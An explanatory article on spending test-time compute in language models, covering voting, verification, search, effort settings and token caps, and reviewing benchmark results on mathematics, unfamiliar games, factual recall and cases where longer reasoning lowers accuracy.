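A small network can partly make up for its size by computing for longer, as the Tiny Recursive Model does when it passes a puzzle through the same two layers hundreds of times. Language models can use more computation by generating more reasoning tokens or several answers. This extra test-time compute helps a good deal with mathematics and unfamiliar games. On factual questions, it often increases the number that models answer without increasing the number they answer correctly.

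### Spending and limiting test-time compute

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways to spend the computation:

- extending a single line of reasoning
- producing several complete answers, then choosing one by a vote or with a checker
- searching through unfinished answers, dropping the weak ones and continuing the promising ones.

Taking the majority vote of several attempts reduces errors only if the model is right often enough. Suppose it answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent. The majority of 15 attempts is then right about 79% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers its accuracy to about 21%.

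With a perfect checker, only one of k attempts needs to be correct. If each attempt is independently right with probability p, the chance of at least one correct attempt is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time would succeed 65% of the time with ten attempts. Running a program's tests can come close to a perfect check. The refinement loops that *ARC Prize 2025* describes also depend on feedback to guide a system as it revises its program for a particular puzzle.

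Searching through unfinished answers is harder because it requires judging reasoning before it reaches a conclusion. Beam search keeps the N highest-scoring unfinished answers at each step. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply when N exceeded 2, and that other models gained nothing from a wider search. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when the attempts differ and can be judged reliably.

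*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) summarises two papers that did much to start this line of research. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that allocating more computation to harder questions makes better use of it. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, found that performance improved as a model reasoned for longer. They lengthened its reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop too early.

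Commercial models usually offer an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, or a thinking budget in tokens. A model can be cut off before it reaches an answer if the budget is a cap, or keep going after it has finished if the budget is a target. Many models use far less than they are allowed. In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), Qwen Plus rarely used more than 400 of the 2,000 tokens it was given to explain a cartoon.

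### Mathematics, code and unfamiliar games

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much current tests underestimate models by stopping them early. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the newest being GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, far more tokens than usual. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they were told whether each answer was correct.

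| Test | Usual limit, in tokens | Extended limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
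| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The programming tests already had generous limits on computation, so the small gains from raising them don't show that programming needs little computation. HealthBench started with a small limit, but raising it more than 600-fold made almost no difference. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

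On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly added 25.2 points when they learned whether they were right and 9.3 when they didn't. These scores count a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, which favours a model that keeps guessing. The feedback also gave the models information they lacked. For example, a model with a shortlist of 9,766 possible phone numbers for Alice would have about a 10% chance of reaching her if it dialled 1,000 of them, but it could not improve its odds by thinking about the list.

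In games with unknown rules, the effort setting changed scores greatly in one setup and hardly at all in another. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores at six effort settings, with the cost of each run. The two columns use different harnesses, which are the programs that connect a model to the games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, designed around the provider's own features, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses older parts of the conversation.

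| Effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the standard harness, maximum effort gave the best score and cost the least, probably because more reasoning per move helps the model work out the game sooner and so need fewer moves. Capping reasoning per move could therefore raise the total cost.

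When the harness preserved Astra's earlier reasoning, effort hardly mattered. On the standard harness, the model may have used much of the extra effort to rediscover what it had already worked out. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* similarly claims that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher and used fewer output tokens when it had better memory of its past moves. In these games, as in Russell and Subramanian's account of bounded optimality, memory can substitute for computation.

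Smaller models also gain from longer reasoning, but only up to a point. Iacobacci and colleagues tested three of them on 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 23% without reasoning, 47% with 2,000 tokens, 73% with 20,000 and 67% with 24,000. It solved 80% when it split 24,000 tokens between three separate attempts and a final call that combined them. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved 53% with 10,000 tokens but only 40% with 24,000. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so differences of this size amount to a few problems.

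### Recalling facts

Unlike a mathematics problem, a question about someone's birthday doesn't contain the information needed to answer it. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, James Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions, with no search tool. They told most of the models to answer only if they were sure. They left out that instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it made both models decline over 80% of the questions.

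They measured false answers as a share of all questions, unlike the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, which leaves out the questions a model gets right. These are some of the results on SimpleQA:

| Model | No reasoning: correct, false | Short reasoning: correct, false | Change in false answers with much longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1%, 24.5% | 41.4%, 14.9% | Up 9 points |
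| GPT-5 mini | 15.0%, 82.4% | 22.1%, 40.6% | Up more than 15 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6%, 29.1% | 22.4%, 48.1% | Up more than 5 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8%, 77.1% | 3.3%, 30.0% | No consistent reduction |

A few hundred tokens of reasoning doubled GPT-5's accuracy and halved GPT-5 mini's false answers. But when GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300, its false answers rose again by more than 15 points. Accuracy changed little for most models. o4-mini's accuracy was almost the same at high effort as at low effort, although it used over eight times as many reasoning tokens.

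James Zhao and colleagues compared answers from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at low and high reasoning effort. On SimpleQA, its rate of false answers was 25 percentage points higher at high effort, and 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. Longer reasoning had made the model more willing to guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute guessing to the way models are scored.

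Two models were exceptions. At high effort, Grok-3 mini's rate of false answers fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA and 8.0 points on FACTS Parametric, another set of factual questions. The rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fell by more than 12 points on SimpleQA. Most of the improvement in both models came from declining more questions. Of the SimpleQA questions on which Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer, it declined 93.1% and answered 6.9% correctly.

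The researchers saw signs of confirmation bias in the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b. In one case the model went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", inventing supporting details along the way. They also report that wrong final answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through its reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. Because its reasoning at high effort was over eight times as long on average, wrong answers appeared after roughly three times as many tokens, but the model then had many more tokens left in which to repeat them.

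Sampling several answers worked better than reasoning for longer. When GPT-5 mini answered each question 15 times and the final answer was chosen by vote, its rate of false answers fell by 8 points, but its accuracy hardly improved. On SimpleQA, 74% of the errors that voting removed became abstentions. Wrong guesses tend to differ and split the vote, which probably helps "I don't know" win.

### Why thinking cannot supply a missing fact

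James Zhao and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the poor results. The right answer to a question about a random fact can influence a model's reply only through the weights, so the reasoning can't contain more information about the answer than the weights do. If a question has m equally likely answers and the weights contain I bits about the right one on average, then

error ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

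where abstentions count as errors.

For a phone number, log₂ m is 23.25. By this bound, a model that has stored nothing about the numbers gets at least 95.7% of them wrong, and in practice nearly all. A model that stores 10 bits per number can get at most 47% right, however much computation it uses to answer. This is consistent with the abstaining system described earlier, which had the same memory budget and could answer for 39 people out of 100.

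The bound also applies to voting and to a model checking its own answers, but not to using a search tool. James Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about obscure and scattered information. With a search tool, more computation raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not change accuracy and raised false answers by more than 10 percentage points.

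### How thinking can recover a stored fact

The bound allows improvement when a model has stored a fact but can't recall it immediately. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues argue that this is common. They tested models with reasoning switched on and off, mostly on simple questions that require no chain of deductions. Reasoning increased the share of questions that a model got right at least once in up to 100 attempts, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

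One experiment tested whether the extra computation helps by itself by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the benefit didn't come only from being in reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased with the length of the filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

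The other cause is the content of the reasoning, which for a simple factual question tends to include related facts that can lead the model to the answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts from the model's reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as context with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

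A model could succeed within 100 attempts by guessing more widely. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested this explanation and found that variety in the answers was not the main cause. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of facts they had not stored. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

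So whether reasoning helps depends heavily on whether the fact is stored, as expected from the bound. This also explains how short reasoning could double GPT-5's accuracy when much longer reasoning added little. The first few hundred tokens may recover most of the facts that reasoning can recover, so that the remaining errors mainly involve facts the model hasn't stored.

In recall by association, the final answer was substantially more likely to be false when the reasoning contained an invented fact. Gekhman and colleagues improved accuracy in a simulation by preferring reasoning whose facts were all true. But they verified those facts with a search tool, which a system could use to look up the answer directly.

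### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

The bound explains why extra reasoning may fail to help, but not why it would harm a model that already had the right answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, given irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right without reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% because it tried to use the irrelevant numbers.

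In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but as Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues found no such decline in performance on standard arithmetic tests.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In some experiments they told the model how long to think. In others they let it answer each question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. On the fruit questions with five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with the second method, but not with the first. A model may write more because it is already confused, so the second method can't show that the length caused the errors. The decline in Opus 4 is better evidence that longer reasoning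 causes errors, because it appeared with both methods.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the second method on four other tests. Without distracting text, longer answers were more accurate on two tests and less accurate on the other two. When distracting text was added, longer answers were less accurate on all four tests for every model in the study. This matters for systems that paste search results into the context window, since some of the results will be irrelevant.

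Comparisons between different questions are even more difficult to interpret, because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to 500 mathematics problems by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% of its medium-length answers right, but 44.4% of its longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking got 84.4% of its longest tenth right, only a few percentage points below its most accurate length group.

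Newer models show a similar pattern. *AbductionBench* (2026) tested how well models infer the best explanation for a set of observations. On long inputs, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 27.5% of the time without written reasoning, 85.8% with three or four steps and 33.3% with eight. On short inputs, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 74.2% with six steps to 47.9% with twelve. The study reports this only as an association, because longer chains also tend to occur on harder cases. The results are therefore weak evidence that long reasoning still reduces accuracy in models released in 2026, but the first few steps clearly improved GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy.

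*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed once puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi passed a certain size. Critics replied that token limits could explain some of the failures. Moving a tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take at least 32,767 moves, or about 164,000 tokens at five tokens per move.

A token limit can make a model look less capable than it is, but a model that finishes its answers can still reason unreliably. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used problems about which items are in front of or behind others, each in two logically equivalent versions. In a run with a limit of 24,000 tokens, at least 99.6% of the finished answers to each version were correct. When unfinished answers were counted as errors, accuracy was 87.0% on one version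 and 79.1% on the other, so most of the failures in that run were due to the limit. On much longer problems, GPT-5.4 at high effort finished every answer but got 94.0% of the original versions right and 65.0% of the equivalent ones.

### Fixed caps and adaptive stopping

A fixed token cap applies equally to easy and hard questions. Suppose 80 questions need 500 tokens each and another 20 need 8,000. A cap of 2,000 uses 80,000 tokens in total and leaves the 20 hard questions unsolved. With a cap of 8,000, the model solves all 100 using 200,000 tokens, provided it stops when it has finished. Making it use 8,000 tokens on every question would take 800,000, so stopping when finished saves three-quarters of the computation without reducing accuracy.

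Real models don't always stop at the right time. When asked about a bail bond from 2006, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached its 256-token limit and answered "I don't know". With a limit of 512, it gave a confident but wrong figure. The lower limit prevented a false statement here only by interrupting the model. Such interruptions also prevented correct answers, since the model's accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than 6 points when the limit increased from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Raising it to 2,048 brought no further gain.

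Adaptive stopping uses a sign of progress to decide when to stop. In one of Iacobacci and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B checked its own answer and tried again only if it judged the answer wrong. With about 4,000 reasoning tokens per attempt, it solved 67% of the AIME problems, compared with 47% for a single attempt of that length and 57% for a single attempt of 8,000 tokens. When the first answer passed the check, the model used about half as many reasoning tokens as in the 8,000-token attempt. Adaptive stopping solved only three more problems than the longer attempt, so the advantage needs a larger test.

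McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When models received no feedback, this rule ended 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam and 94% on FrontierMath before the tokens ran out. It ended only 66% on TerminalBench, where models can learn from the results of their commands. The rule saves a lot of computation when a model has stopped producing new answers, but the repeated answer can still be wrong. On factual questions, a model may repeat a false answer because its own earlier reasoning led it there.

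A moderate cap on reasoning tokens is most useful for factual questions without a search tool. A few hundred tokens seem to bring most of the improvement in recall, and a few thousand can make the model guess much more often. Caps may also help with simple questions surrounded by irrelevant text. They can save money where extra reasoning adds nothing. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), for example, GPT-5 classified texts slightly better with about 300,000 tokens than with a method that used 1.5 million.

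Preventing a model from reasoning at all before it answers is usually a mistake. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) looked at problems on which large models did worse than small ones. Asking for direct answers without reasoning shrank the accuracy gap from about 44 points to 8, but it made both large and small models less accurate.

For difficult mathematics and unfamiliar games, a tight cap on reasoning removes computation the model could have used. Developers do better to let the model continue until a reliable check confirms its answer or it stops making progress. For factual questions, a cap doesn't settle when the model should abstain. With only about 300 tokens of reasoning, GPT-5 mini still gave false answers to 41% of the SimpleQA questions.
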